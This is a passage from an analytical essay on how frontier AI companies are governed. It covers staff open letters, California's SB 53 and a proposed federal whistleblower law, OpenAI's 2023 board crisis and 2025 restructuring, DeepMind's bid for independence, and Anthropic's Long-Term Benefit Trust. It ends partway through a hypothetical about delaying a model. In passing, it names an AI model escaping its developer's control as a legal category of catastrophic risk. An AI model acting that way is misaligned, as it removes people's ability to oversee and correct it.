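OpenAI told The New York Times that it was proud of its safety record and agreed that rigorous debate was crucial. It gave Goldman almost the same response that August when she asked about Kokotajlo's estimate. OpenAI had already dropped its ban on criticism the month before the letter, so the letter did not cause that change. The fourth principle was the hardest for any company to accept, because it would let employees decide when the internal process had failed and then publish secrets.

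"Pacing the Frontier", published on 28 July 2026, drew far more support. akrolsmir (2026) copied the list that day, when it had 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous. The named signatories included Dario Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. A recruiter and an account executive at Anthropic and a product manager at Meta also signed, so the concern was not confined to research teams.

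The signatories wrote that AI companies might be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then outrun people's ability to understand or control the systems. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the "technical and governance tools" for pacing development. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. In *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026), Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had spoken to many of them, said they wanted the option of a pause, not a pause itself.

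| | A Right to Warn (2024) | Pacing the Frontier (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Signatories at launch | 13 | 1,134 |
| Anonymous | 6 (46%) | 267 (24%) |
| Employers, past or present in 2024 | OpenAI 11, Google DeepMind 2 | Anthropic 533, OpenAI 330, Google 191, Meta 62, others 18 |
| Who would have to act | AI companies | The American government |
| Companies' response | OpenAI welcomed debate and defended its record | OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it |
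| Measurable result | None that can be traced to the letter, though California later required some similar protections | More than 1,300 signatories by September |

Andrew Trask, whom thezvi quotes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, estimated that 9.8% of Anthropic's staff had signed the second letter by the evening of its launch, compared with 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google DeepMind. The percentages are rough because he took the staff totals from LinkedIn. Senior people signed at a much higher rate.

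Careful wording helped the letter attract more signatories. thezvi thinks the organisers deliberately left the dangers vague so that people with different fears could sign. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that AI could wipe out humanity, called the result "softpedaling". Both descriptions are fair. Lawmakers would have learned more from a blunter letter about what the most worried staff believe, but fewer executives would have signed it.

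OpenAI and Anthropic supported the petition. Altman said OpenAI had helped shape its language, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The petition is therefore weak evidence of whether staff disagree with their managers. Signing it took much less courage than signing "A Right to Warn", at least at these two companies, although hundreds of people still withheld their names.

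The endorsements did not require either company to delay a model or give up any power over its staff, and any pace that governments set would also bind their rivals. The executives may be sincere, but their support does not show what they would do without a common rule. Such a rule may be a long way off, because President Trump has dismissed the need for a slowdown.

Staff and managers are more likely to disagree about what a company should do alone in the meantime. Turner thinks both OpenAI and Anthropic should slow down on their own. Coxon signed the July petition and resigned six weeks later. According to Mint's *Anthropic, OpenAI employees raise AI safety concerns*, Axios reported in November that researchers and executives at both companies were divided over whether to keep developing the most advanced models, and some researchers wanted to pause training. If a thousand employees asked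 their own company to pause training, its reply would reveal much more than an endorsement of "Pacing the Frontier".

### What the law protects

An employee with evidence of a specific danger may achieve more by reporting it than by signing an open letter. California has long protected workers who report suspected violations of the law to the authorities or their managers. The state's SB 53 adds protection for some employees of companies that develop frontier models.

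SB 53's whistleblower protections cover employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. They need reasonable cause to believe either that the company has broken the law or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk. SB 53 defines catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. An AI model must also contribute in one of a few ways, such as helping to make a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's control.

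| | SB 53 | Proposed federal law |
|---|---|---|
| Who is protected | Employees responsible for critical safety risks | Current and former employees, and contractors |
| What they can report | A specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk, or a breach of SB 53 | Breaches of federal law, security weaknesses, or failure to deal with a substantial and specific danger |
| To whom | California's attorney general, federal authorities, a manager, or a colleague with power to investigate | Federal regulators, the US attorney general, Congress, or a manager |
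| Status | In force | Not yet law |

Companies must not punish these employees for such a report or use a contract to prevent one. The largest developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and inform their directors about the reports at least every quarter. These requirements resemble the second principle in "A Right to Warn", though nobody has shown that the letter led to them. An employee who sues over retaliation has to show that the report contributed to it. The company must then produce clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action without the report.

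Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 with bipartisan support. It would protect many people whom SB 53 leaves out, including engineers who build models but have no formal responsibility for safety. Coxon, who researched how to train models, might well have been one of them.

Neither law would protect someone for going straight to the press or posting on X. That gap could matter in disputes like the one over the three researchers OpenAI dismissed in October 2026 over suspected leaks to an outside safety researcher. Even if the information had revealed a catastrophic danger, SB 53 would not have protected a report to an outside researcher.

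### Dangers that break no law

Ordinary whistleblower law works best when an employee can name the rule the company broke, but much of what worries safety staff at AI companies is legal. No American statute sets a minimum testing period for models, so a tester who had one week, as with GPT-4o, could not report the schedule itself as an offence. Giving safety researchers far less computing power than they expected may also be legal.

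SB 53 narrows this gap by requiring the largest developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish. If a company skips a test that its framework requires, staff can report a breach of the law. But the company can rewrite the framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. An employee who thinks the new rules are reckless then has no breach to report, and would instead have to show that the rules create a specific and substantial danger.

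Gradual harm is even harder to report. If a chatbot slowly damages the mental health of thousands of users, there may be no single incident that meets the definition of catastrophic risk. The law is also poorly suited to general dangers. Coxon feared that competition would push every company to build self-improving systems before anyone could control them, but he had no broken rule or particular model to report. By his own account, Anthropic had not yet cut the corners he was worried about.

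## Control by a nonprofit board at OpenAI

Directors can act on a warning without first finding that someone broke the law, and can dismiss a chief executive they no longer trust. OpenAI's directors dismissed Sam Altman on those grounds in November 2023, but he returned to the job five days later. The directors owed their duty to a nonprofit's mission and not to investors, so the episode is the best available test of whether such a board can overrule the commercial interests around it.

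### The 2019 design

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit whose directors chose their own successors. Donations could not pay for their plans, so in 2019 they moved the staff and the business into a new company that could take investors' money, beginning with $1 billion from Microsoft. *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, by the Harvard legal scholars Fried and Reiter (2026), describes how the arrangement worked.

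The new company capped its investors' returns at a fixed multiple of what they had put in, and anything above that went to the nonprofit. OpenAI set the multiple at 100 for its first investors, so someone who put in $10 million could receive at most $1 billion. The cap would matter only if OpenAI became enormously successful. Until then, investors gained from every extra dollar of profit, as they would in any other company.

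The nonprofit's control of the company was a much stronger protection. The nonprofit's directors ran the company, and their only duty was to build artificial general intelligence that was safe and benefited humanity. Only a minority of them were allowed to have a financial interest in the company. OpenAI told every investor that it would be wise to view their investment "in the spirit of a donation". Microsoft eventually held 49% of the company and had committed up to $13 billion, but had no seat on the board.

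The design kept most of the directors away from the money, but employees still received equity.

### Five days in November 2023

On the morning of Friday 17 November, the board had six members: Altman, Greg Brockman (who chaired it), chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, former Facebook executive Adam D'Angelo, Georgetown University researcher Helen Toner, and Tasha McCauley, a management scientist at the RAND Corporation. Three other directors had left that year and the board had not replaced them, so four votes were a majority.

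At noon, Sutskever, D'Angelo, Toner and McCauley told Altman in a video call that they were removing him as chief executive and as a director. The board then announced that he had not been "consistently candid" with it, and made Mira Murati interim chief executive. Microsoft had only a few minutes' notice. Brockman, who was to lose his position as board chair but keep his job at the company, resigned in protest.

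By Saturday, Microsoft and other investors were pressing the board to take Altman back, and OpenAI's senior managers were negotiating with the directors. In these talks Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told the directors that it could not be their duty to let the company die. One of them replied that the company's destruction "could be consistent with the board's mission".

On Sunday the board replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, the former head of the streaming site Twitch. It told staff that dismissing Altman had been "the only path to advance and defend the mission". Late that night Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI research team there and that colleagues would join them.

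By the end of Monday, 700 of OpenAI's 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to follow Altman to Microsoft unless the directors resigned and reinstated him. They wrote that they "may choose to" leave, which did not commit them to leaving, and that Microsoft had assured them of jobs. Murati and Sutskever both signed, and Sutskever said publicly that he regretted his part in the dismissal. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, promised to match their pay.

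Talks went on through Tuesday, and by Wednesday 22 November the board had given in. Altman returned as chief executive but did not rejoin the board until March 2024. D'Angelo kept his seat, the other directors left, and Bret Taylor and Larry Summers joined him. Microsoft gained the right to send an observer to board meetings.

### What the directors had against Altman

Many early reports of the directors' motives came from unnamed sources. Fried and Reiter, relying on press reports, write that the board acted at least partly out of fear that Altman was commercialising products too hastily and secretively. The reports also described a quarrel over a research paper in which Toner criticised OpenAI's approach to safety and praised Anthropic's.

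Witnesses under oath have talked mostly about Altman's honesty. In an October 2025 deposition for Elon Musk's lawsuit, Sutskever confirmed that he had sent directors a 52-page memo accusing Altman of a consistent pattern of lying and of setting executives against one another. He had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year, and much of his evidence came from Murati. Gioino (2026), in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*, notes that former directors testified at the 2026 trial that Altman had misled them. Murati also testified, and Khaleej Times reported that she accused Altman of sowing "chaos" and distrust.

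Toner gave an unsworn first-hand account on The TED AI Show podcast in May 2024. She said that the board learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter, that Altman had not told it he owned OpenAI's start-up fund, and that he had given it inaccurate information about the company's safety processes on several occasions. Shear, who took over from Murati, wrote during the crisis that the board had not removed Altman over any specific disagreement about safety.

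Taylor, OpenAI's new chair, responded to Toner by citing a review that the reconstituted board had commissioned from the law firm WilmerHale. In March 2024, OpenAI reported that the reviewers had found a breakdown in trust and concluded that the directors had acted within their discretion, but that Altman's conduct had not required them to dismiss him. The reviewers also found that concerns about product safety or the pace of development had not caused the decision. OpenAI published only a summary, so outsiders cannot assess the evidence behind these findings.

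The directors therefore probably dismissed Altman because they had stopped believing what he told them. Their distrust still matters for safety, because a part-time board learns about safety work mainly from the chief executive and the people below him. But the people who were there offer little support for the claim that the board was stopping a dangerous product.

### Why the vote did not hold

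The board legally controlled the company, but it gave way on the dismissal because most of what made the company valuable could move elsewhere. No court or regulator reversed the decision.

Employees could leave within days, and California does not enforce contracts that stop people from joining a competitor. Microsoft supplied the cloud computing that OpenAI's models ran on and had rights to use OpenAI's technology. Nadella told an interviewer that week that Microsoft could carry on even if OpenAI disappeared. Investors could refuse to put in more money. If most employees had left, the board would have kept the company's name, its contracts and its copy of the models, but with very few people to work on them.

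The employees' threat to leave and Microsoft's offer to Altman depended on each other. Seven hundred employees could plausibly threaten to leave together because Microsoft had jobs, chips and money for them. Microsoft's offer to Altman was valuable because the staff were likely to follow him. If Microsoft had stayed neutral, the staff would have needed another employer that could hire hundreds of people and give them thousands of chips, and very few could.

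A nonprofit that controls an older kind of business has less to fear from mass resignations. Fried and Reiter discuss the Hershey Trust, which holds about 80% of the votes in the chocolate maker Hershey and uses its income from the company to support a school. They are interested in the trust's purpose, but the company's assets matter too. If Hershey's managers all resigned, the trustees would still have the factories and the brand.

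The director who said that destroying OpenAI could serve the mission was right in principle, since a charity set up to prevent harm may have to shut down a harmful business. But the board could not have stopped dangerous work by closing OpenAI or threatening to, because the same people would have built similar models at Microsoft, whose directors answer to ordinary shareholders.

### Why the staff signed

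Employees had a strong financial reason to want Altman back. They had been about to sell shares in a tender offer led by Thrive Capital, one of the investors that campaigned for his return. TIME reported that the company was worth more than $80 billion at the time. With Altman gone and colleagues leaving, the sale might have collapsed and the shares become nearly worthless.

Suppose an employee had $2 million in shares and expected to lose 90% of that if the company fell apart. Even if one more signature raised the chance of Altman's return by only 0.1 percentage points, signing would be worth $1,800 to that employee. Signing carried little risk, because the letter did not oblige anyone to resign and Microsoft had promised jobs. An employee who didn't care about the money but wanted to keep working with the same team had just as good a reason to sign.

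The 700 signatures on the letter are poor evidence that 700 people were loyal to Altman. The best counterexamples are Murati and Sutskever, who both signed even though Sutskever had written the case against Altman and Murati had supplied much of the material. Toner said that staff believed they had to choose between Altman's immediate return and the end of OpenAI. She said people wanted to save the company partly because of the share sale, and partly because they were attached to their colleagues and work. She also said that people were afraid to oppose Altman because they had seen him retaliate. Once most employees had signed, a missing name would have been easy to notice.

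The board made all this worse by explaining so little. "Not consistently candid" could have meant anything from a crime to a badly worded email, and the directors gave staff no examples to help them judge. By the third day, the board had appointed two interim chief executives. The signatories quoted the remark about destroying the company back to the directors, which must have confirmed many people's worst fears.

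A better explanation from the board might have won over some staff and given the rest a reason to wait. It probably would not have been enough, because the two people who knew the evidence best signed the staff letter anyway. Fear of losing the company, for financial and other reasons, seems to have mattered most. Loyalty is harder to measure, since almost everyone loyal to Altman also stood to lose if OpenAI collapsed.

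The directors could have prepared for this by finding a permanent successor, briefing Microsoft and a few respected researchers, and waiting until after the share sale. But anyone they told could have warned Altman, who knew the staff and investors much better than the directors did.

### The 2025 restructuring

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to end the nonprofit's control and make it a large shareholder in a public benefit corporation with no cap on profits. SoftBank, a major investor, had made new funding conditional on removing the cap. Fried and Reiter report that OpenAI dropped the part about control in May 2025, after talks with civic leaders and the attorneys general of Delaware, where the nonprofit is incorporated, and California, where it mainly operates.

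The final version of OpenAI's recapitalization took effect on 28 October 2025. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, had spent more than a year reviewing the plans, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). She issued a "Statement of No Objection", which set conditions but did not endorse the deal. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received 26% of the company and a warrant that entitles it to more shares if the company's value rises far enough. Microsoft held 27%, and employees and other investors held the remaining 47%.

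| | 2019 structure | Since October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Type of company | Capped-profit company | Public benefit corporation, no cap |
| Who controls it | The nonprofit's directors, directly | Directors whom the Foundation appoints |
| Duty on safety and security | Mission only | Mission only |
| Duty on other matters | Mission only | Balance the mission, shareholders' finances and the interests of people affected |
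| Other shareholders' power over directors | None | Can remove up to a third of them in a year |
| Other checks | General charity law | Written conditions set by two states |

The Foundation appoints every director of the company. Holders of two-thirds of the non-Foundation votes can remove some of them. If votes followed the ownership shares of October 2025, Microsoft had about 36% of those votes (27 out of 74), so the other shareholders could not remove a director without it. The Foundation chooses the replacement, and could pick someone just like the director who was removed.

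The conditions that OpenAI signed with the California Department of Justice (2025) require directors to consider only the mission on safety and security questions, and not "the pecuniary interests of stockholders or any other interest". On all other questions, directors must balance three interests, with little legal guidance on how to do so. Under Delaware law, an informed director with no personal stake meets this duty unless "no person of ordinary, sound judgment" would approve the decision. Shareholders would therefore find it very hard to win a case over lost profits, and a director who favoured profit on a question unrelated to safety would have much the same protection.

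The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt the release of a model, even one that passes the company's own risk thresholds, whereas the internal Safety Advisory Group can only make recommendations. Halting a release is also easier than dismissing a chief executive. If the committee held back one model for a month, employees would keep their jobs and most of the value of their shares, so they would have little reason to walk out, and no rival could take over the delayed model. But the committee depends on the company's staff for test results and has few other ways to learn that a model is dangerous.

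The same people still hold most of the seats on both boards. At the start, seven of the Foundation's eight directors also sat on the company's board, all except Zico Kolter, the committee's chair. Delaware's conditions, as listed in WGMD's *DE Attorney General Kathy Jennings Completes Review of OpenAI Recapitalization*, gave the Foundation a year to ensure that at least two of its directors, including the committee's chair, were not on the company's board. Even with two, most of its directors could approve a sales plan as company directors and then decide as Foundation directors whether it served humanity.

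The Foundation also has a financial interest. In late 2026, OpenAI was seeking a valuation of $1.25 trillion from investors. If the Foundation still held 26% of the company, its stake would be worth $325 billion at that valuation. A delay that lowered the company's value by 1% would cost the Foundation more than $3 billion that it could have given away. The directors will know this when they make decisions about safety, though they may not take it into account.

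Robert Weissman, co-president of the consumer group Public Citizen, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control "is illusory" because there was no evidence of it ever imposing its values on the company. He overlooks November 2023, when the nonprofit's directors tried to impose their judgement and lost. In its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), the campaign Not For Private Gain counted 20 concessions that the attorneys general had won. It still thought the restructuring was contrary to OpenAI's charitable purpose, but called the result "a substantial improvement" on the first proposal, mainly because safety decisions must put the mission first.

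The attorneys general may be the most important part of the new design. They receive notice of major governance changes and can apparently step in if the Foundation appoints, or fails to remove, directors who act against the mission. No outside authority backed the board during the 2023 dispute. An attorney general still could not order researchers to stay, but could make it harder for the company to strip the Foundation of its powers in response to a safety decision.

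### Musk's lawsuit and the planned listing

Musk, who had given OpenAI $38 million and left its board in 2018, sued in 2024, accusing Altman and Brockman of "stealing a charity". According to the Free Press Journal's *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'*, he sought $150 billion in damages, Altman's removal and a reversal of the restructuring.

On 18 May 2026, after deliberating for less than two hours, nine jurors unanimously found that Musk had sued too late. Their verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted it at once and dismissed his claims. Musk had three years to sue for breach of charitable trust and two years for unjust enrichment. Because he sued in August 2024, those limits ruled out harms before August 2021 and August 2022 respectively. He said he had understood OpenAI's transformation only in 2023, while OpenAI argued that someone so close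 to its early work should have known much sooner.

OpenAI's lawyer William Savitt called the suit "a hypocritical attempt to sabotage a competitor", since Musk owns a rival AI company. Musk had a commercial motive, but the verdict did not settle whether he was right about the charity. Musk said he would appeal. International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026) reports a separate appeal by his company xAI in a dispute over trade secrets.

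The outcome leaves enforcement of OpenAI's charitable purpose mainly to the attorneys general, and California's has already sued the company over its safety practices.

OpenAI also plans to sell shares to the public. It said in June 2026 that it had filed preliminary papers with the American markets regulator, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI IPO Timeline Slips* (2026), and had hoped to list as early as September. Altman called any valuation below $1 trillion a "nonstarter", according to a New York Times report cited in The Decoder's *Altman won't go public for less than $1 trillion* (2026). Exame's *OpenAI enfrenta resistência para captar US$ 20 bilhões* (2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that by 1 December the company was aiming to list in the first half of 2027 and was struggling to raise $20 billion privately, having sought $30 billion at a higher valuation in September.

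Fried told Gioino that if the governance structure made a listing difficult, he would not be surprised to see OpenAI ask the attorneys general to change the 2025 agreement. Reporters have so far attributed any difficulty mainly to OpenAI's losses and investors' doubts about AI spending, rather than its governance. OpenAI's operating loss in its most recent quarter was about $13.5 billion. But a company losing money this fast constantly needs investment, and investors can demand changes to the board as a condition of providing it, as SoftBank did when it demanded a change to the cap on investors' returns.

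A listing would also let more shareholders sue. While OpenAI is private, only holders of at least 2% of its shares can claim that directors failed to balance the three interests. At a valuation of $1.25 trillion, that is $25 billion in shares. After a listing, $2 million in shares would be enough. The claims would still be hard to win, but they could take up a lot of the directors' time.

### Fried's case against independent guardians

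Fried and Reiter use "guardians" for people who choose their own successors and can override investors for the sake of a mission. Critics usually expect guardians to intervene too little, because the company needs investors' money and its founders and staff own shares. Fried and Reiter think guardians may also intervene too much, because they answer to nobody and no pay scheme can reward them for benefiting humanity. Nothing therefore prevents them from harming both investors and their own mission.

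Their main example is the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought it in 2000, it agreed to an independent board with power to protect the brand's social mission. In 2021 that board announced, over Unilever's objections, that it would not renew the licence of the company that sold its ice cream in Israel. Unilever then faced boycotts and lawsuits, and American state pension funds sold its shares. In 2022 Unilever gave the Israeli company the right to sell the ice cream permanently, the opposite of what the board had wanted.

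Fried and Reiter think OpenAI followed the same pattern. The nonprofit's directors, whom they call guardians, nearly wiped out the investors, but Altman stayed and most of the directors left. Murati and Sutskever, whom Fried and Reiter count among the more safety-minded leaders, later left to found competitors. "So it seems like overall safety has been harmed by the guardians' attempt," Fried told Gioino. He and Reiter think the risk remains under the 2025 structure, because the directors still choose their own successors and may still ignore profit. They see less danger at Anthropic, where a large enough majority of shareholders can end the Trust.

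Fried and his co-author do not claim that guardians always fail, and they say they do not know whether OpenAI's are good for society. Their evidence includes only two companies whose guardians investors could not remove. Fried has been an expert witness in a confidential arbitration connected to one of the disputes, and the paper's acknowledgements thank Summers, who joined OpenAI's board as part of the settlement with Altman, for his comments. Readers should know about both connections, though neither makes the argument wrong.

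Investors did not lose much at OpenAI. The company was worth a little over $80 billion before the board dismissed Sam Altman, and three years later it was seeking a valuation of $1.25 trillion. New investment accounts for some of the rise, but far from all of it. Fried and Reiter say the board harmed "or at least endangered" investors, but only "endangered" is accurate. OpenAI had also warned those investors in writing that its mission came first.

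Judging whether the dismissal harmed the mission requires a comparison with what would have happened if the board had done nothing. Jan Leike and other safety researchers left in 2024, but some would probably have left anyway because of their dispute over compute. Murati and Sutskever might have stayed longer. But the dismissal eventually produced extensive sworn evidence about how OpenAI's leaders treat their board, which no regulator would otherwise have had.

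A better reply is that OpenAI's directors failed because they were too weak. Fried and Reiter call them "fully insulated" because investors had no legal right to remove them. Yet Microsoft, Thrive and the staff forced out three of the four within five days. A formal right for investors to dismiss the board would only have made this quicker. On this reading, OpenAI's case supports the usual criticism that commercial interests prevail, and lends little support to the fear that unaccountable directors will act without restraint.

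Fried and Reiter could correctly answer that a weak board can still cause a crisis as it loses power. OpenAI's board had one drastic power and not enough support to use it. This is a better argument for giving a board smaller powers that it can use early, such as direct access to test results and a veto over a single release, than for letting investors overrule it. The people a dangerous model might hurt are mostly not investors. The new safety committee is closer to a board with these smaller powers, but nobody will know whether it works until it blocks a model that OpenAI badly wants to sell.

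### DeepMind's bid for independence

DeepMind's founders faced the same problem, but they sought a protected structure after they had sold the company. Google bought DeepMind in 2014 and agreed to set up an ethics board. DeepMind's leaders then spent years negotiating for an independent legal structure. The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2021 that one of their ideas was a legal form used by nonprofit groups. DeepMind's leaders reasoned that a single company should not control AI as powerful as they hoped to build. Google ended the talks, and DeepMind told its staff in spring 2021.

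The account comes from people familiar with the negotiations, so Google's reasons are less certain than the result. Google had paid for the laboratory and covered its large losses, and it would have been giving up control of something it increasingly needed for its own products. The 2023 merger with Google Brain tied DeepMind even more closely to those products.

| | OpenAI | DeepMind |
|---|---|---|
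| When the mission had legal protection | From the start, before outside investors arrived | Never, though its leaders sought it after the sale |
| Who could refuse a change | The nonprofit's directors, and later two attorneys general | Google |
| What happened in a conflict | The directors used their power and had to retreat | Google ended the talks |

DeepMind's leaders could have threatened to leave, as OpenAI's staff did, but unlike OpenAI's staff, who had Microsoft, they would have needed to find another backer with a comparable supply of chips and money. DeepMind's founders also had less bargaining power by 2021, when they were asking an owner to give up control for nothing in return. They could have made independence a condition of the sale in 2014, when Google still had to persuade them to sell. OpenAI's nonprofit had its rights before the investors came, and even when the company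 was short of money in 2025, it could not simply take those rights away because it first had to satisfy two states.

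## Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

DeepMind's leaders asked for independence after selling their company, whereas Anthropic's founders wrote an independent committee into the terms of an early investment round in 2021. In 2023 the committee became the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can now elect a majority of the company's directors. But when the company listed its shares in November 2026, the founders gained a special share of their own, and the Trust is much weaker if they oppose it.

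### The 2023 design

When Anthropic announced the Trust, it justified it by citing externalities, the costs and benefits that fall on people who never agreed to a deal. Someone who might be hurt by a dangerous model has no contract with its developer and, unlike customers, workers and suppliers, cannot bargain over terms or charge the company for the risk. The directors of a public benefit corporation may consider that person's interests, but only stockholders can elect, remove or sue the directors. Anthropic therefore wanted part of its board to answer to someone other than investors.

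The Trust got this power through a special class of stock, Class T. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, by the lawyers Morley, Berger and Simmerman, describes the original timetable. The Trust would first elect one of Anthropic's five directors, then two and finally three, as time passed or the company raised more money. Anthropic promised that the Trust would elect a majority of the board within four years. The three lawyers drafted the arrangement as Anthropic's outside counsel, so they know it well but are defending their own work.

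Most trusts hold property for particular people, who can sue if the trustees neglect them. The Long-Term Benefit Trust is a "purpose trust", which serves an aim instead. It shares Anthropic's aim of developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity. Humanity cannot sue the trustees, but according to Morley and colleagues, the company can enforce the trust agreement, and so can groups of stockholders who have held a large enough stake for long enough. Both are more likely to object to trustees who cost Anthropic money than to trustees who let Anthropic release a risky model, though a large stockholder who worried about safety could use the same right.

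Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees after a year-long search. Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their successors, but they must first consult the directors and the chief executive. The short terms are meant to make trustees judge one another often. They also mean that a trustee who challenges the company needs the other trustees' support to stay in office.

Trustees can ask Anthropic for any information reasonably suited to the Trust's purpose. The company may refuse in some cases, such as to protect customers' confidential data or to avoid a clearly unreasonable amount of work. It must also tell the trustees in advance about certain actions that could significantly change the company or its business. This notice does not let them veto the action, so trustees who opposed a planned merger would have to rely on the directors they had elected.

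Most changes to the Trust would need the trustees' agreement, but a large enough supermajority of stockholders could make changes without it. The required majority would grow as the Trust gained power. Anthropic defended this "failsafe" by writing, "We are empiricists and want to see how it works," and by arguing that people rarely get something so new right the first time.

### Five classes of shares

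The Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026), a lawyer's comparison of the seven drafts of Anthropic's prospectus, reports that only the Trust had special control in the first confidential draft. A later draft added Class F, the founders' special share.

The table is based on the cover page of Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the version of the prospectus filed on 2 November. Some details come from Lichtenberg's *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (2026).

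| Class | Holder | Votes | Economic rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and other ordinary stockholders | One per share, 49.9% of general votes in total | Full |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google, and Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund | None, except where the law requires them | Same as Class A |
| F | The founders' company (one share) | 50.1% of general votes, including elections of directors the Trust does not choose | None |
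| T | The Trust (one share) | Elects and removes a majority of the board, with no general vote | None |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters | None |

*Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that the powers of the Trust and the founders cannot be added together because they apply to different votes. Between them, the Trust and the founders can elect every director. Anthropic tells buyers of Class A shares that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of any stockholder vote.

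The founders' control does not depend on how much of the company they own. Their holdings listed in the prospectus total about 1.7 billion Class A shares, counting certain options. That is roughly 10% of the company, based on the Public Benefit Fund's 846.8 million shares being about 5%. If the founders keep their promise to give away 80% of their equity, they will own about 2% and still cast 50.1% of the general votes.

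If the remaining founders can't reach a majority on how to use the Class F share, its votes are split in the same proportions as the Class A votes, which leaves the decision to the ordinary stockholders. The share has no fixed expiry date, but it ends once the number of remaining founders has been below three for 90 days.

| Founders remaining | Founders needed to direct the 50.1% |
|---|---|
| 7 or 6 | 4 |
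| 5 or 4 | 3 |
| 3 | 2 |
| 2 or fewer, for 90 days | The share ends |

Control would therefore become more concentrated as founders left. If only three founders remained and two of them were Dario and Daniela Amodei, the siblings could outvote every other stockholder on general matters.

### Who chooses the directors

loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a post on the forum LessWrong, set out who was on the board in early October, before the listing.

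| Elected by | Seats | Directors |
|---|---|---|
| The Trust | 4 | Reed Hastings, Chris Liddell, Vas Narasimhan, one seat empty |
| Common stockholders | 2 | Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei |
| Preferred stockholders | 1 | Yasmin Razavi |

The Trust had a majority of the board seats, but one of them was empty, so its appointees made up only half of the sitting directors. Under the rules then in force, Amodei, as chief executive, could break a tie, so his side would have won a three-to-three vote.

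Anthropic says in its amended prospectus that the directors elected through Class T will be a majority of the board's "authorized members." This refers to the number of seats, so it remains true when one is empty. The founders' share now determines who fills the seats that the Trust does not control.

According to reports about the prospectus, the Trust can fill three of the seven board seats alone but needs a board committee's consent to fill a fourth. thezvi also calls one of the seats "trickier" than the others. The cover page does not mention a committee, but Anthropic says there that the Trust "generally" has authority over these directors, which leaves room for an exception.

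If the reports are right, the Trust is weaker than its designers said it would be. In 2023 they promised it three of five board seats, a majority. On a board of seven, the Trust would need a fourth seat for a majority, and it could get that seat only with someone else's agreement.

Companies usually leave the choice of new directors to a nominating committee, and Nasdaq normally expects its members to be independent. Anthropic is exempt because the Trust's power over the board makes the company a "controlled company". According to KSL, Anthropic has used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei, the chief executive's sister, on its nominating and corporate governance committee. If that is the committee whose consent the Trust needs, she has a say in choosing a director who could cast the deciding vote to dismiss her brother.

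### Who can overrule the Trust

In 2024 Zach Stein-Perlman, who followed AI companies' safety commitments, argued that the Trust might be powerless. Stockholders could apparently overrule it, and Anthropic had not published the terms. At the time, the obvious worry was that a few large investors would lose patience with trustees who slowed the company down.

There is now much less reason for that worry, because Amazon and Google generally have no votes and other outside investors could not reach a supermajority of the general votes without the founders.

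The founders are now the greater threat to the Trust. After reading the prospectus, thezvi concluded that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. The employees' share of that power comes from their Class E shares, which are mostly tied to their charitable pledges. Morley and colleagues had presented this failsafe as a protection for stockholders. If thezvi is right, the people who can use it are mostly the executives the Trust is supposed to check and their staff.

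Stein-Perlman's complaint about secrecy lasted longer. In October 2026 loops found nothing in Anthropic's certificate of incorporation that would let stockholders override the Trust. The certificate allowed Class T stock to become ordinary stock, but only with the consent of the Trust and of large majorities of several other classes. loops inferred that any override had to be in the trust agreement, which was not public. Anthropic has since disclosed more about the Trust to investors in the prospectus, three years after it began citing the Trust as evidence that it would balance profit with safety.

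Employees' votes could protect the Trust as well as threaten it. People who have pledged a large part of their fortune may care more than most about Anthropic's mission, and safety staff can hold Class E shares too. But votes based on pledges favour those who joined early, because they have more valuable stock and can pledge a larger part of it. If an early employee pledges half of a million vested shares and a recent recruit pledges a quarter of 20,000, the early employee pledges 500,000 shares to the recruit's 5,000 and would have about 100 times as many votes. Early employees have also worked with the founders longest, and may trust them more than they trust a group of outsiders.

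When the Class F share ends, Class E ends too, so the founders and employees would lose their special votes at the same time. thezvi expects the Trust to run Anthropic from then on. Public stockholders would elect the other directors, but slowly, because the board would be divided into three groups of similar size, each serving three-year terms. Companies once widely used this arrangement to resist hostile takeovers.

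The Trust would then be at its strongest, and nearly everyone who set it up would be gone. Fried and Reiter's fear of unaccountable guardians would apply far better to that Trust than to the present one.

### A six-month delay, vote by vote

Suppose Anthropic has finished a new model, its safety staff want six more months of testing, and Dario Amodei refuses. Suppose also the other two directors whom the Trust does not choose support him.

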